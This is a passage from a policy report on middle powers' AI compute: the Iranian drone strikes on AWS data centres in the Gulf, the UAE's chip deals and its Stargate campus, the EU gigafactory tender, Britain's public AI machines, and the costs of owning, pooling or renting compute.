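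An armed attack can destroy the chips. On 1 March 2026, early in Iran's war with the United States and Israel, drones struck two Amazon data centres in the UAE. Another drone came down near a third site, in Bahrain, and damaged it (Fortune, 2026). The Uptime Institute, a data centre advisory firm, called the strikes the first confirmed military attack on one of the largest cloud companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. The strikes damaged the buildings and cut power to Amazon's equipment, and water from the firefighting did further damage.

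About 60 Amazon services went down in the region, according to 404 Media. Banks, payment systems and companies in the UAE suffered severe outages. Amazon divides each cloud region into "availability zones", separate groups of data centres that can take over from one another after a fire or power failure. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains that this arrangement failed because the attack disabled two of the UAE's three zones at once. Amazon told customers to restore their systems from remote backups and move their work out of the Middle East.

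Recovery took far longer than the first reports suggested. At the end of April, Amazon expected to need several more months, according to Developing Telecoms' *AWS says restoring UAE and Bahrain cloud regions will ‘take several months’*. On 15 September it announced that it could not recover data held only in one of the UAE zones. *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that Amazon's Bahrain region was effectively offline, with damage in several zones. Amazon was replacing equipment but gave no date for restoring service. By then the UAE was considering underground data centres, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*.

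Most of Amazon's customers recovered because the company could serve them from other regions. A state whose only accelerators are in one building would have no other site to use. It could restore a model's weights from a hard disk in another city, but it would need new chips to run them, and possibly a new building. If it spread 10,000 H200s evenly over five sites, losing one site would leave 8,000, enough for 500 copies of Kimi K3. Smaller sites are less efficient, as the earlier calculations showed, but that may be acceptable for a country within range of an enemy's drones.

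Foreign ownership can also affect the risk of attack. An American company's presence could deter some attackers, but Iran's Revolutionary Guard gave Amazon's support for the American military as its reason when it claimed responsibility for the strike. An Emirati-owned data centre might have been a less attractive target, though Iran also fired at other targets in and around Dubai.

CNAS concludes that governments should worry less about where their data is and more about whether services survive a crisis. It notes that the UAE's rules on keeping data in the country limited the use of backups abroad. A 2021 fire at the French company OVH's data centre in Strasbourg similarly destroyed the data of thousands of customers who had no backup elsewhere. The argument is sound for fires and bombs, but the withdrawal of Fable 5 in June showed the danger of depending on another country. A backup in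 Virginia would survive an attack on Dubai, but an American order could block access to it. A state that fears both dangers needs to run its most important services at more than one site at home and keep encrypted copies of its data abroad.

### How long installed chips protect a state

Installed chips are much harder to take away than a remote service, which is the best reply to these worries. Anthropic had to switch off Fable 5 worldwide after a single letter from Washington, but no such letter could switch off chips that a ministry keeps in its own building and runs with its own staff and a downloaded model. Even the November rule relies partly on the threat of withholding future deliveries. It gives data centres that already provide significant compute to Chinese companies 90 days to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions".

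The chips should also last for years. Large cloud companies generally depreciate their servers over five or six years, based on estimates of useful life, but some chips last longer. Amin Vahdat, a Google vice president, said in 2025 that the company's seven- and eight-year-old TPUs were still fully in use. Google has its own engineers, spare parts and software, so a ministry under embargo might not be able to keep its chips running as long.

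For a short dispute, a ministry could manage with much less. In a 19-day cut-off like the one in June, a stock of 10,000 chips would lose about 50, even at Meta's fault rate. After two years without parts, it would lose about 1,700. Hospitals that need the same number of patient summaries as before may hardly notice, unlike companies with foreign rivals.

This protection is much weaker if a foreign company owns or operates the chips, because the host then has to take control of them before it can use them. It also does little against pressure over future supply. A state that wants more chips next year has a reason to follow American wishes now, even if the ones it already owns are secure. The UAE, for example, accepted security terms in return for its chips. A government can resist such pressure until its hospitals, companies and armed forces need better chips.

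## Selling compute abroad as a source of leverage

A state that imports its chips depends on the seller, but it might gain some leverage if other countries came to depend on the computing it supplies. It would need far more chips than it uses itself, but it would not need a frontier developer. Leicht calls such a state an "AI oil power" and thinks the United Arab Emirates (UAE) has the best chance of becoming one.

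### What a seller could gain

Leicht describes four levers, the simplest of which is rental income. A state with cheap energy, large sites and a reputation for reliability can buy chips and rent them out at a profit. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a 100-megawatt data centre filled with Nvidia's Blackwell chips earns nearly $200 million a month at current prices once fully running.

A seller with enough of the market could also restrict supply and raise prices. Leicht suggests that it could blame energy shortages, double bookings or necessary repairs rather than announce an embargo.

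In a severe crisis between the United States and China, a country that sells compute abroad could change sides and offer its American chips to China. Leicht envisions an offer of about 2 million H100-equivalents, nearly three quarters of China's estimated stock in 2026.

The last lever is selling compute to a state that urgently needs it. If Germany suddenly decided that it had fallen behind in AI, it could not build huge data centres quickly. A seller with capacity ready could demand political favours as well as a high price. Leicht compares this to Qatar's diplomatic gains in Berlin when Germany needed gas after Russia attacked Ukraine.

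Renting out compute makes a state richer but does not by itself change what anyone else does. It also conflicts with restricting supply to pressure customers, because they will not sign long contracts with a supplier known for using repairs as a pretext to withhold compute.

### How far the oil comparison holds

The comparison depends on the seller's market share, how easily buyers can switch, whether anyone can store the product, whether sellers can coordinate, and what the seller has to import.

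Leicht uses a benchmark of 5 percent market share, taken from the major oil producers. He thinks the threshold for compute could be higher, because the sellers have no equivalent of OPEC, the oil exporters' organisation. It could also be lower, because buyers have no stockpiles and would feel a cut in supply at once. Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that even a single-digit share would probably be enough "to inflict real costs" if the host could credibly take it offline. The two figures are compatible, but neither comes from a model of how buyers would respond. Whether the host can credibly threaten a cutoff matters more than its exact share, and a buyer harmed by a cutoff may still refuse to make concessions.

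A given share also matters less in a fast-growing market. If world compute grows 2.6-fold a year, losing 5 percent of it sets the world back by about 20 days. Oil production grows so slowly that replacing the same share could take years. A seller could do more damage by cutting off one customer that relied on it heavily, but its leverage would then come from that customer's dependence rather than from its share of world compute.

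Switching suppliers is technically easier for compute than for oil. A customer can copy a model's weights to another data centre in minutes or hours, although a large training run is harder to move. Amazon told its customers to move their work elsewhere after the Iranian strikes in March. But the customer still has to find free chips, and may have to outbid someone else when they are scarce, so a seller has most leverage in a shortage and little in a glut.

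Because compute cannot be stored, withholding it hurts the seller as well as the buyer. An oil producer can leave oil in the ground and sell it next year, but unused chip time cannot be sold later, and the chips keep ageing. On the revenue estimate above, a seller that switched off a gigawatt of Blackwell chips would lose nearly $2 billion a month. It would save little except electricity, which Phillips-Robins and colleagues put at less than 5 percent of revenue in their basic American case.

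OPEC's members can raise prices together because they control a large part of the world's oil. Five American companies own about 71 percent of the world's compute, and they would gain customers if a group of host countries cut supply. Host countries also might not control the chips within their borders.

The comparison with oil is weakest on the need for imported chips. A compute exporter has to keep buying new chips from American companies, and Washington can stop the deliveries, whereas an oil exporter may buy foreign drilling equipment but already has the oil. Leicht therefore calls seizing the chips strategic suicide in ordinary times. He thinks the lasting advantage is being able to get chips running quickly when other countries lack the electricity or the permits. Unlike the chip supply, electricity and permits are under the host country's control, as wells are under an oil exporter's.

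### The UAE's turn to American suppliers

The UAE first tried to build its AI industry with both American and Chinese technology, mainly through G42, a company chaired by the national security adviser, Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed. According to Joshi, this strategy failed in 2023, when the Biden administration restricted exports to the UAE because of its close ties to Chinese technology firms. The UAE then reduced its use of Chinese technology and aligned its security standards with American ones, though it kept several important partnerships with China.

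In May 2025, during a visit by President Trump, the UAE and US governments announced a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, the largest outside the United States. G42 would build it, and American companies would help operate it. *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (U.S. Department of Commerce, 2025) reserves the computing power for American hyperscalers and approved cloud providers, and commits both governments to stricter checks on customers. The UAE can therefore host a great deal of compute without being free to choose who uses it.

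The first gigawatt is called Stargate UAE. G42's partners are OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and the Japanese investor SoftBank. According to Gulf Today's *UAE to build the world's largest set of AI data centres* (2025), they promised that the first 200 megawatts would start running in 2026.

Progress has been slower than Leicht thought plausible in 2025, when he expected the whole UAE to have about 2 million H100-equivalents through 2026 if everything went well. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, updated on 18 November 2026, still puts the Stargate site's capacity at zero. The last column of the table below assumes that the world had 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and that this total grows 2.6-fold a year.

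| Capacity | H100-equivalents | Share of world compute |
|---|---|---|
| Leicht's forecast for the whole UAE through 2026 | 2 million | 4% |
| Stargate UAE, November 2026 | 0 | 0% |
| First 200 megawatts, projected for December 2026 | 253,000 | 0.5% |
| Full gigawatt, projected for January 2028 | 2.02 million | 1.5% |

Leicht expected 2 million chips to be 5 to 10 percent of world supply. World supply has grown so much that 2 million would now fall below that range.

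Epoch AI's figure of zero covers one site, and the UAE has other data centres. The cloud Oracle operates for Abu Dhabi's government, for example, has roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. The figure also relies on a satellite image from November 2025 and on company statements. Construction has now finished on the two buildings for the first 200 megawatts, and Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* reports that they are entering commissioning, the testing that precedes normal operation. The companies may therefore meet their 2026 target or miss it only narrowly.

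The whole 5-gigawatt campus would hold about 10 million H100-equivalents if each gigawatt held as many as the first. To make up 5 percent of the world total, it would have to be complete by about the middle of 2028. That looks unachievable because Epoch AI expects only the first gigawatt by then, although faster chips in later buildings would raise the campus's total.

The war with Iran has made the schedule less certain. In April, Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate as a target and showed it beside an air base used by American aircraft. *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) summarises a Reuters report that the UAE now plans to replace the single campus with smaller, protected sites across the country. Reuters could not establish whether anyone had approved the plan or how it would affect the schedule.

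### What the UAE obtained and what it gave

The UAE has obtained much easier access to American technology. Reported export agreements would let G42, Oracle or both acquire 100,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year. In July 2026, a Commerce Department rule went further, giving the Emirati government, G42 and its cloud company Core42 access to advanced chips without a licence. The rule also made it easier to buy American military equipment and satellites. American companies operating in the UAE, including Amazon and xAI, no longer need licences for AI chips there either (Freifeld, 2026, *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*).

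In return, the UAE has accepted limits on its technology partners and customers, and it may also have to give up control of G42, its leading AI company. The Federal Register rule *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) requires G42 and Core42 to become American companies by 6 April 2027 or reapply for approval. Their current approval expires automatically on that date unless the Commerce Department acts, according to Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Upgrades the UAE to Favorable Export Control Status*. G42 has considered selling some of its shares to American investors, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Al Bayan's *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026).

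Most of the reasons the Commerce Department gave for Washington's generosity toward the UAE in July had nothing to do with computing. It cited the UAE's help against Iran, its role as a trading hub and Emirati investment in the United States worth more than $1 trillion. The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war with expanded access* likewise describes the chips as a reward for military aid. Compute does not explain the generosity, because Stargate UAE was not yet running. The prospect of it may have helped, and the Commerce Department mentioned the 2025 agreement.

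Some critics doubt the official reasons. The Commerce Department also promised to look favourably on licence applications involving MGX, an Emirati state-backed investment firm. MGX had paid for a $2 billion stake in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance with a digital currency issued by a company linked to Trump's family. Senator Elizabeth Warren condemned the decision and called for the commerce secretary to testify, as *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) reports. Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline*, find it unclear what the United States got in return for relaxing its controls. Mattone (2026), in *Trump sblocca i chip per gli Emirati, nonostante il rischio cinese*, reports that other critics fear the computing capacity could end up rented to Beijing.

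Money is the UAE's most obvious contribution. Joshi cites reports that it has spent $148 billion on AI at home and abroad since the start of 2024. Epoch AI puts the capital cost of Stargate UAE's first gigawatt at $37.9 billion and thinks G42 will probably own the chips and OpenAI will use them. This arrangement weakens the UAE's bargaining position. Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that a host can negotiate more easily with a company that has sunk capital into its territory, but much of the capital sunk into Stargate UAE would be Emirati. If the two sides fell out, OpenAI would lose a supplier, but G42 would still own the chips and have to pay for them.

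The UAE's energy matters mainly because the government can deliver it quickly. Officials can order state-owned utilities to put AI first, while an American developer often has to deal with several utilities, regulators and landowners. Phillips-Robins and colleagues calculate that a one-year delay costs a 100-megawatt American data centre $543 million over its life, more than a doubling of electricity prices would. Even the UAE has limits, though, because the campus at full capacity could use power equal to a quarter of the country's current demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026).

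The UAE's location also has commercial value, because nearly half of the world's population lives within 3,200 kilometres. But Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a typical data centre is worth only 3.5 percent more over its life in the UAE than in the United States. In their short-war scenario it is worth 1.7 percent less, and in their long-war scenario 7.8 percent less. An American company that has not yet built in the UAE would therefore lose little by building elsewhere, provided it can find another site with power.

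### G42's supercomputer in India

The UAE's clearest attempt to supply compute to another state is a planned supercomputer in India. G42 agreed in February 2026 to set it up with the American chip company Cerebras and an AI university in Abu Dhabi, and the two governments formalised the deal in May. The UAE will provide the capital and Cerebras the chips, while Indian law will govern the machine and require its data to stay in India.

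The supercomputer's planned speed is 8 exaflops, or 8 × 10^18 operations a second. That equals the peak speed of about 4,000 to 8,000 H100s, depending on the numerical precision the figure assumes. India's public AI programme already had 38,000 GPUs in early 2026. If those are comparable to H100s, the supercomputer would increase the programme's capacity by a tenth to a fifth. It would be one of the most powerful AI systems in India, but the government could manage without it.

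The deal also differs from an oil shipment because the machine will be in India. G42 could withdraw its engineers or stop paying for upgrades, but it could not remove the chips against India's wishes. If G42 becomes an American company, the US government will have a further claim over a system that India accepted partly to avoid relying on the great powers alone.

For now, the UAE gains a foothold in a very large market. Joshi reports that G42 wants to build, own and operate such facilities for other governments, and that India is the first to sign up. This could suit countries whose laws forbid sending sensitive data to Abu Dhabi. It would give G42 steady customers and perhaps earn the UAE government some goodwill, but it would give them little power to restrict those countries' supply of compute.

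### Saudi Arabia and countries with less money

Saudi Arabia has similar ambitions. HUMAIN, an AI company backed by its sovereign wealth fund, plans more than 6 gigawatts of computing capacity and says it is on schedule despite the war. Al-Eqtisadiah's *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026) reports that HUMAIN wants to raise an initial $2.5 billion from Saudi and foreign investors. At the cost Epoch AI estimates for Stargate UAE, that sum would pay for about 66 megawatts, or 1 percent of the plan. HUMAIN can borrow and raise more later, but much of its plan still needs funding, while the UAE already has finished buildings and a major customer.

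Most middle powers are further away. Under the assumptions in the table above, a state would need almost 7 million H100-equivalents to have 5 percent of world compute at the end of 2027. Based on Stargate UAE's projected cost, they would require about $127 billion and more than 3 gigawatts of power. South Korea's planned frontier project, one of the more ambitious public efforts, has $3.5 billion in government funding.

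Slow construction would be an obstacle even for a government with enough money. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a large data centre takes 34 months from approval to first operation in Britain, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany, compared with 22 in the UAE. The European Union announced its gigafactories in early 2025, but construction had not begun by June 2026. In 2025, Leicht expected the gigafactories and France's larger plans together to supply perhaps 2 percent of the world's compute in early 2027.

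A country could still rent out a smaller stock of chips, but it would have to compete on price with the hyperscalers and the Gulf. Leicht points out that rental prices for older chips have been volatile and sometimes low, and that the better contracts go to suppliers with large, dependable capacity. Most of the national projects he looked at aimed for 100,000 to 500,000 H100-equivalents, which is useful at home but too little to affect the world market.

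### What a group of hosts could change

Together, middle powers have a larger share. The European Union, Japan, Britain and South Korea host about 8 percent of the world's compute, which is above Leicht's benchmark and within Carnegie's single-digit range. Phillips-Robins and colleagues think a coordinated bloc could gain a position like that of OPEC members in energy. But these countries mostly use their chips themselves, and American companies own many of them. If the group took its data centres offline, its own hospitals and banks would be among the first to be harmed.

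A group of countries would probably do better to bargain over future sites than to threaten to cut off existing supply. Its members could agree on the same conditions for any foreign company that wants to build, such as a tax, security inspections or a guaranteed share of the chips in an emergency, so that a company could not play one member off against another. The conditions would have to be modest, because locations often differ in value by only a few percent and a member with an empty site would be tempted to offer a discount.

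The group's bargaining position would improve if the United States ran short of places to build data centres, because Canada's hydropower, Australia's sunshine and northern Europe's wind would be worth more to American companies. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite an estimate that AI data centres will need more than 100 gigawatts worldwide by 2030, and they expect slow grid connections and local opposition to hold back American construction. The Gulf cannot easily make up an American shortfall alone, since its six monarchies together generated only about 800 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2023, less than a fifth of the American total.

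Phillips-Robins and colleagues want the United States to lead such a coalition as a loose network against China, not a cartel against American buyers. Members would gain investment and a say in common rules, but they could hardly threaten to withhold compute from the coalition's leader. A group without the United States would be freer to do so, and Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, has called for middle powers to work together more. Such a group would still need American chips, however. France and the UAE, for example, are planning a data centre venture worth more than $30 billion, and the more of that money the venture spends on Nvidia's hardware, the more the two countries will have to lose in a dispute with Washington.

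## Cost, idle capacity and the option to pool stocks

Few middle powers can expect to sell much compute abroad, so their stocks have to be worth the cost at home. Leicht doubts that many will be. He thinks most national projects are heading for a "No Man's Land", with more chips than their sensitive uses require and too few to serve a whole economy, train a frontier model or influence the world market.

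The earlier estimates support his point about size. The sensitive health and military jobs needed little more than 1,000 chips, while agents for a million office workers needed about 800,000. Most of the national projects he looked at fall between those two figures, at 100,000 to 500,000 chips. By comparison, OpenAI had 1.7 million at the end of 2025.

A government that buys chips before deciding how to use them may end up with the wrong chips or security, because different uses have different requirements. Leicht also expects political support for later clusters to collapse if the first ones have no customers. The European Union and Britain have both published enough about their programmes to test these claims.

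### Europe's AI gigafactories

The EU's "AI gigafactories" are large data centres that private consortia will build and run with public support. The *Tender Specifications* (2026) of EuroHPC JU, the body that runs Europe's shared supercomputers, call for seven sites, which are smaller than the four or five first planned. Four medium-sized sites must each start with at least 25,000 H100-equivalents and grow to at least 75,000. Three large sites must each start with at least 40,000 and grow to at least 100,000. These minimums add up to 220,000 H100-equivalents in the first phase, slightly less than the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE, and 600,000 in the second.

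None of the seven gigafactories exists yet. Bids were originally due on 12 November 2026. In October the European Commission extended the deadline to 3 December after receiving no offers, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA tras no recibir* (2026). The absence of offers is weak evidence of a lack of interest, because the original deadline was still three weeks away. In November EuroHPC JU gave bidders for the medium-sized sites until 4 February 2027, because some member states had not finished their budget procedures (EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026)). A consortium has up to 18 months from signing its contract to start operating. If world compute keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, the first phase of all seven sites would make up less than 0.1 percent of world compute at the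 end of 2028.

The tender calls for each site to handle everything from developing very large models to running them at scale, for researchers, public authorities, start-ups and industry. EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026) also promises "large-scale frontier AI training". However, the sites need not be able to process classified information, which rules out some of the work that most justifies having domestic chips.

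EU law defines a gigafactory as having three to four times as many advanced processors as the most powerful European "AI factory", the EU's name for its smaller AI computing centres. The most powerful is currently Germany's JUPITER, with about 24,000 H100-equivalents, so the tender requires 75,000 or 100,000. Basing the size on an existing machine fits Leicht's complaint that governments choose a quantity of computing power before they choose a use for it.

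On the other hand, the tender makes private investors bear most of the risk of idle capacity. According to the tender, each gigafactory will cost an estimated €4–5 billion at least, which the consortium must raise. The EU and the member states only buy computing time, over five years. The EU's payments cannot exceed 17 percent of the cost of the computing equipment, and the states must at least match them. Bidders must also show that they have customers, for example with letters of intent. A consortium that doesn't expect to find customers therefore has good reason not to bid.

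But large American cloud companies can rent much of the capacity, and the services they sell from it are exempt from the programme's general sovereignty conditions. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026), an opinion piece from a European think tank, argues that the companies with enough demand to make the sites viable probably include those whose dominance the EU wants to reduce. A gigafactory could therefore be fully rented and profitable without making Europe much harder to coerce.

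### Britain's public AI machines

Britain's AI Research Resource already has working machines. Isambard-AI in Bristol has 5,448 Nvidia GH200s, each with an H100-class processor. Dawn in Cambridge has 1,024 slightly slower Intel GPUs, according to the University of Cambridge's *Access to Dawn*. Together they provide about 6,300 H100-equivalents, or 2 percent of the estimated British stock. A £36 million upgrade with AMD chips should increase Dawn's computing power sixfold. Wired-Gov reports that installation was due to begin in spring 2026, and the government added AMD to the programme's official list of partners in August.

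The government plans to expand the programme at least twentyfold by 2030. The *UK Compute Roadmap* sets aside over £1 billion for this, out of up to £2 billion for public computing. If the starting point is the two original machines, the result would be about 126,000 H100-equivalents, which is within the range that worries Leicht. Twentyfold growth in five years is about 1.8-fold a year. If the world's compute grows 2.6-fold a year, the programme's share of it would still fall to about a sixth of what it was.

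| | EU gigafactories | British public machines |
|---|---|---|
| H100-equivalents planned | 220,000 at first, 600,000 later | About 126,000 by 2030 |
| H100-equivalents running | None | About 6,300 before Dawn's upgrade |
| Users | Researchers, public bodies and companies, including foreign cloud companies | Researchers and small and medium-sized companies |
| How full | Not yet open | No figures found |
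| Stated purpose | Training and running very large models | Research and innovation in Britain |

The British machines serve a clearer purpose than the gigafactories. Projects must take place in Britain and aim to benefit it, and access is free. Leicht's thresholds don't really cover a research facility, which can be useful at almost any size because each additional chip lets another project run. The best case for such a facility is therefore scientific. A minister who wants to keep hospitals running during a cut-off would still have to reserve chips and prepare the software.

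Wired-Gov describes the Dawn upgrade as a response to "long-standing limitations on access", so a shortage of machine time seems more likely than idle chips. But users will queue for free machine time even if some of their projects are worth less than the electricity they use. The government would learn more about the value of that time by asking what users would have paid for it elsewhere.

### The accounts of a 100-megawatt site

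If Britain's planned 126,000 H100-equivalents used as much power per unit of computing as Stargate UAE's first phase, they would need about 100 megawatts. Phillips-Robins and colleagues modelled a commercial data centre of that size, filled with Nvidia's Blackwell chips. In their model, an American site is worth about $10 billion, which is the present value of twelve years of cash flow plus an estimate of what the business is worth at the end.

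| Change | Effect on lifetime value |
|---|---|
| One-year delay | –$543 million |
| 18-month delay | –$877 million |
| Electricity 50% dearer | –$221 million |
| Electricity twice as dear | –$441 million |
| 20% tariff on servers assembled in Taiwan | –$172 million |
| Revenue 5% higher | About +$850 million |

A delay is expensive mainly because it postpones the owner's revenue. Construction typically takes 18 months longer in Germany than in the United States, and a delay of that length would cost an American site $877 million. Electricity prices matter less, since even British industrial prices, about three times the American level, would cause a loss of roughly $880 million, or 9 percent of the value.

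Idle chips can reduce the site's value more than either. In the model, customers use 70 percent of the capacity. If they used only 50 percent, revenue would fall by 29 percent. A 5 percent change in revenue changes the site's value by about 8.5 percent. If that ratio held for large falls, the site would lose about half its value at 50 percent use and all of it at about 30 percent.

The owner must also keep buying chips. In the model, the owner replaces them every four years, so a site needs three generations in twelve years. Based on Epoch AI's cost estimate for Stargate UAE, a 100-megawatt site costs about $3.8 billion. If computing equipment accounts for 70 percent of that, each generation costs about $2.7 billion and three cost about $8 billion, compared with $1.1 billion for the building, power and cooling. The EU's first contracts pay for only five years of service, one year longer than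 the model keeps each generation of chips.

The shortage of memory chips in 2026 makes new equipment more expensive, because every accelerator needs a lot of fast memory. The shortage could also delay deliveries. The tariff example assumes that sellers pass on 60 percent of the tariff, which raises the price of the affected servers by 12 percent. If the shortage raised the price of all the site's computing equipment by the same percentage, each generation of equipment would cost about $320 million more before tax.

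These figures describe a commercial site whose owner finances it from profits and charges $10 per GPU-hour. If a free research machine is delayed, scientists lose time but the state loses no rent. Electricity is a heavier burden for a public owner because no customer pays the bill. At the American price used in the model, 7.5 cents per kilowatt-hour, a constant 100 megawatts costs about $66 million a year. At three times that price, it costs almost $200 million a year, more than a third of the annual amount if Britain's £2 billion is spread over five years.

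### Is a stock bought today an option on tomorrow?

Defenders of a stock without a clear use can say that it keeps choices open. Nobody knows how much inference a country will need in 2030 or whether foreign suppliers will still be willing to sell. A state that already has sites, power connections and experienced engineers could expand faster than one starting from nothing. Leicht accepts that this option has value but thinks a build-out without customers or a firm political purpose won't last long enough to realise it.

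The parts of a computing stock lose value at very different rates. Phillips-Robins and colleagues write off buildings, power and cooling over 15 years and computing equipment over four. Monthly revenue at their site could fall from nearly $200 million to tens of millions by the time it replaces its chips. A power connection can even gain value when connections are scarce. British projects outside Scotland can wait five years or more for a grid connection, and delivery of large transformers takes more than two years in North America.

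With capital at 6 percent a year and the write-off periods above, an empty 100-megawatt site with power and cooling costs roughly $140 million a year to hold, while the computing equipment for it costs about $820 million a year, whether or not anyone uses it. Suppose a ready site would save a commercial owner two years, and that this time is worth roughly $1.1 billion. Holding the site for two years then pays off if the chance of needing it is above about one in four, and holding it for five years pays off if the chance is above about two in three. Even an empty site is therefore worth holding only if the state thinks it will probably expand soon.

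An empty site may also occupy a grid connection that a factory could use, and halls designed for today's chips may need rebuilding for hotter and heavier equipment. Engineers lose their skills if they have nothing to run, but they don't need a huge machine to practise on. SK Telecom trained its second large model on 512 chips. A powered site, a few thousand busy chips and a permanent team would preserve most of the option without a large stock of idle chips. Idle chips usually lose value, although those bought before a shortage can hold their price for a while.

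The EU's tender works somewhat like an option. The EU has committed €1 billion to the first phase and may add up to €4 billion for the second if its next long-term budget allows. The sites must eventually support 120 or 150 megawatts, probably enough for more than the minimum number of chips. The terms protect the public buyer less well against falling prices. They cap the second-phase price of a unit of computing performance at the price in the original bid, which is a weak limit when new chips do the same work far more cheaply. The second-phase price will therefore depend heavily on how hard EuroHPC JU bargains.

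### Pooling money

A group of allies could try to cross the frontier threshold together. Leicht estimates that an allied frontier project would cost about $500 billion over four years, or about 0.4 percent a year of the combined economic output of the EU, Japan, Britain, South Korea and Canada. At Stargate UAE's cost, that would pay for about 27 million H100-equivalents, more than the United States hosts now. But Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect the biggest American technology companies to spend $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026 alone, more than the allies would spend in four years.

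The seven gigafactories would cost about €28–35 billion in total, less than a tenth of Leicht's figure. The EU has pooled some of its money, but it wants to spread the gigafactories over at least seven member states because each government that contributes money wants jobs and computing power at home. A single site with all 600,000 chips of the second phase would be slightly larger than Project Rainier was at the end of 2025, but under the EU's plan no site has to have more than 100,000.

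A frontier project would make this problem harder. The members would have to agree on who hosts the main site, who may use the model for military work and what happens if a member elects a government that opposes the project. They would also need American chips for a project meant partly to reduce their dependence on American models.

### Training across distant sites

Linking national machines seems to avoid the dispute over location. Suppose two countries, each with 25,000 H100-equivalents, want to train a model the size of Kimi K3 together. Each site keeps a full copy of the model and trains it on different text. The sites then have to combine their changes to the model, or the copies will diverge.

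If each update uses 32 million tokens, the two sites need about one second to compute it at 40 percent of peak speed. The changes to 2.8 trillion parameters take up 5.6 terabytes at 16 bits each, and sending them over a 100-gigabit link takes seven and a half minutes. With ordinary training methods, the chips would be idle for that whole time after each update.

In 2023, Google DeepMind published DiLoCo, a way around this. Each site makes hundreds of updates on its own before the sites combine their results. The sites can also send their changes in a shorter, less precise form. The table shows the share of time the chips in the example would spend computing if they stopped work during every exchange.

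| When the sites exchange changes | 100 gigabits a second | 1 terabit a second |
|---|---|---|
| After every update, 16 bits per parameter | 0.2% | 2% |
| After 500 updates, 16 bits | 53% | 92% |
| After 500 updates, 4 bits | 82% | 98% |

Communication therefore need not rule out joint training, especially as sites can keep computing while they send data. The harder problem is getting the combined model to learn as well as one trained at a single site. Google researchers reported in 2025 that DiLoCo's results improved relative to ordinary training as models grew, but they tested it only up to 10 billion parameters. In 2024 the American start-up Prime Intellect used a version of DiLoCo to train a 10-billion-parameter model on three continents. The run used a trillion tokens of text and about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, 3 percent of what SK Telecom used for A.X K1. Google has trained its much larger Gemini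 models across several data centres, but it owns the fast network between them.

The EU's rules reflect these limits. A gigafactory may consist of sites in several countries, but one site must have at least 75,000 accelerators by the second phase. EuroHPC JU suggests using the smaller sites for backup, balancing workloads or specialised processing. *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory* (Stan, 2026) describes a plan to run sites in Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Sweden as one facility, with Nokia supplying the network. If the bid succeeds, it will test how far four countries can pool their computing power.

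Even perfect links between the sites would not add much capability. Two sites with 25,000 chips each would have 50,000 together, a tenth as many as Project Rainier. Every participating site would also hold a copy of the model, so a spy could steal it from whichever country has the weakest security.

### Sharing inference and reserves

Inference is much easier to share than training. Korean users sleep while Europeans work, so partners in distant time zones could lend each other chips that would otherwise be idle. Such lending would suit public websites or scientific work better than patient files, which may have to stay in the country.

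Partners could also share a reserve. If five countries each need 128 chips for an essential service and each keeps a full spare set, they need 1,280 chips. If they share one spare set, they need 768, or 40 percent fewer. Sharing works for a fire or a local power failure, which will probably hit only one country at a time. It fails if all five need the spare chips at once, as they might if the United States withdrew a model they all used.

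The partner that hosts the reserve also has to honour the agreement in a crisis. In March 2020, France and Germany restricted the supply of protective masks even to other EU countries. A written priority rule and regular drills would make a shared reserve more credible, but a government would still be wise to keep enough chips at home for its emergency services.

### What else the money could buy

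A government should compare a stock of computing power with what else the money could buy. The table uses Stargate UAE's construction cost and assumed prices of $2 per chip-hour, $200,000 a year per engineer and $20 a month per subscription.

| Use of $1 billion | What it buys |
|---|---|
| Building a data centre | About 53,000 H100-equivalents, before electricity and staff |
| Renting chips | 57,000 H100s for one year |
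| Hiring engineers | 1,000 people for five years |
| Paying for foreign models | Subscriptions for 4 million employees for one year |

Owning chips is cheaper than renting them if the work is steady. Over four years, the state would break even on buying chips if it used them a little more than a quarter of the time, not counting electricity and staff. Below that level it should rent. Owning therefore makes sense for a health service with a constant workload, and renting for a university that trains one large model every two years.

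Hiring engineers can be a better investment than buying more hardware. SK Telecom's engineers tripled the speed of their chips. Doing the same with 10,000 H100-equivalents would be like adding another 20,000, which would cost about $380 million at the construction cost above. Fifty engineers cost $50 million over five years, so they would pay for themselves if they achieved about an eighth of that gain. Many owners start with better-tuned systems than SK Telecom did, but a government that buys 10,000 chips and hires nobody to tune them is probably wasting some of its money.

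Paid access is the quickest way to give millions of people a strong model. It adds nothing to autonomy, but it lets a government learn which tasks people use AI for, how many tokens those tasks take and which ones could not be interrupted for a week. A ministry could spend a year on subscriptions and training before it orders chips, and would then have the estimate of demand that Leicht finds missing. Helping hospitals and small companies adapt their records and working methods to AI also prepares for a later stock of chips, by creating the users it would need.

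The state could also invest in a part of the chip supply chain that other countries need, which might give it more bargaining power than a stock of imported accelerators. This suits countries that already have strong companies in that supply chain, because a new supplier can take many years to become hard to replace.

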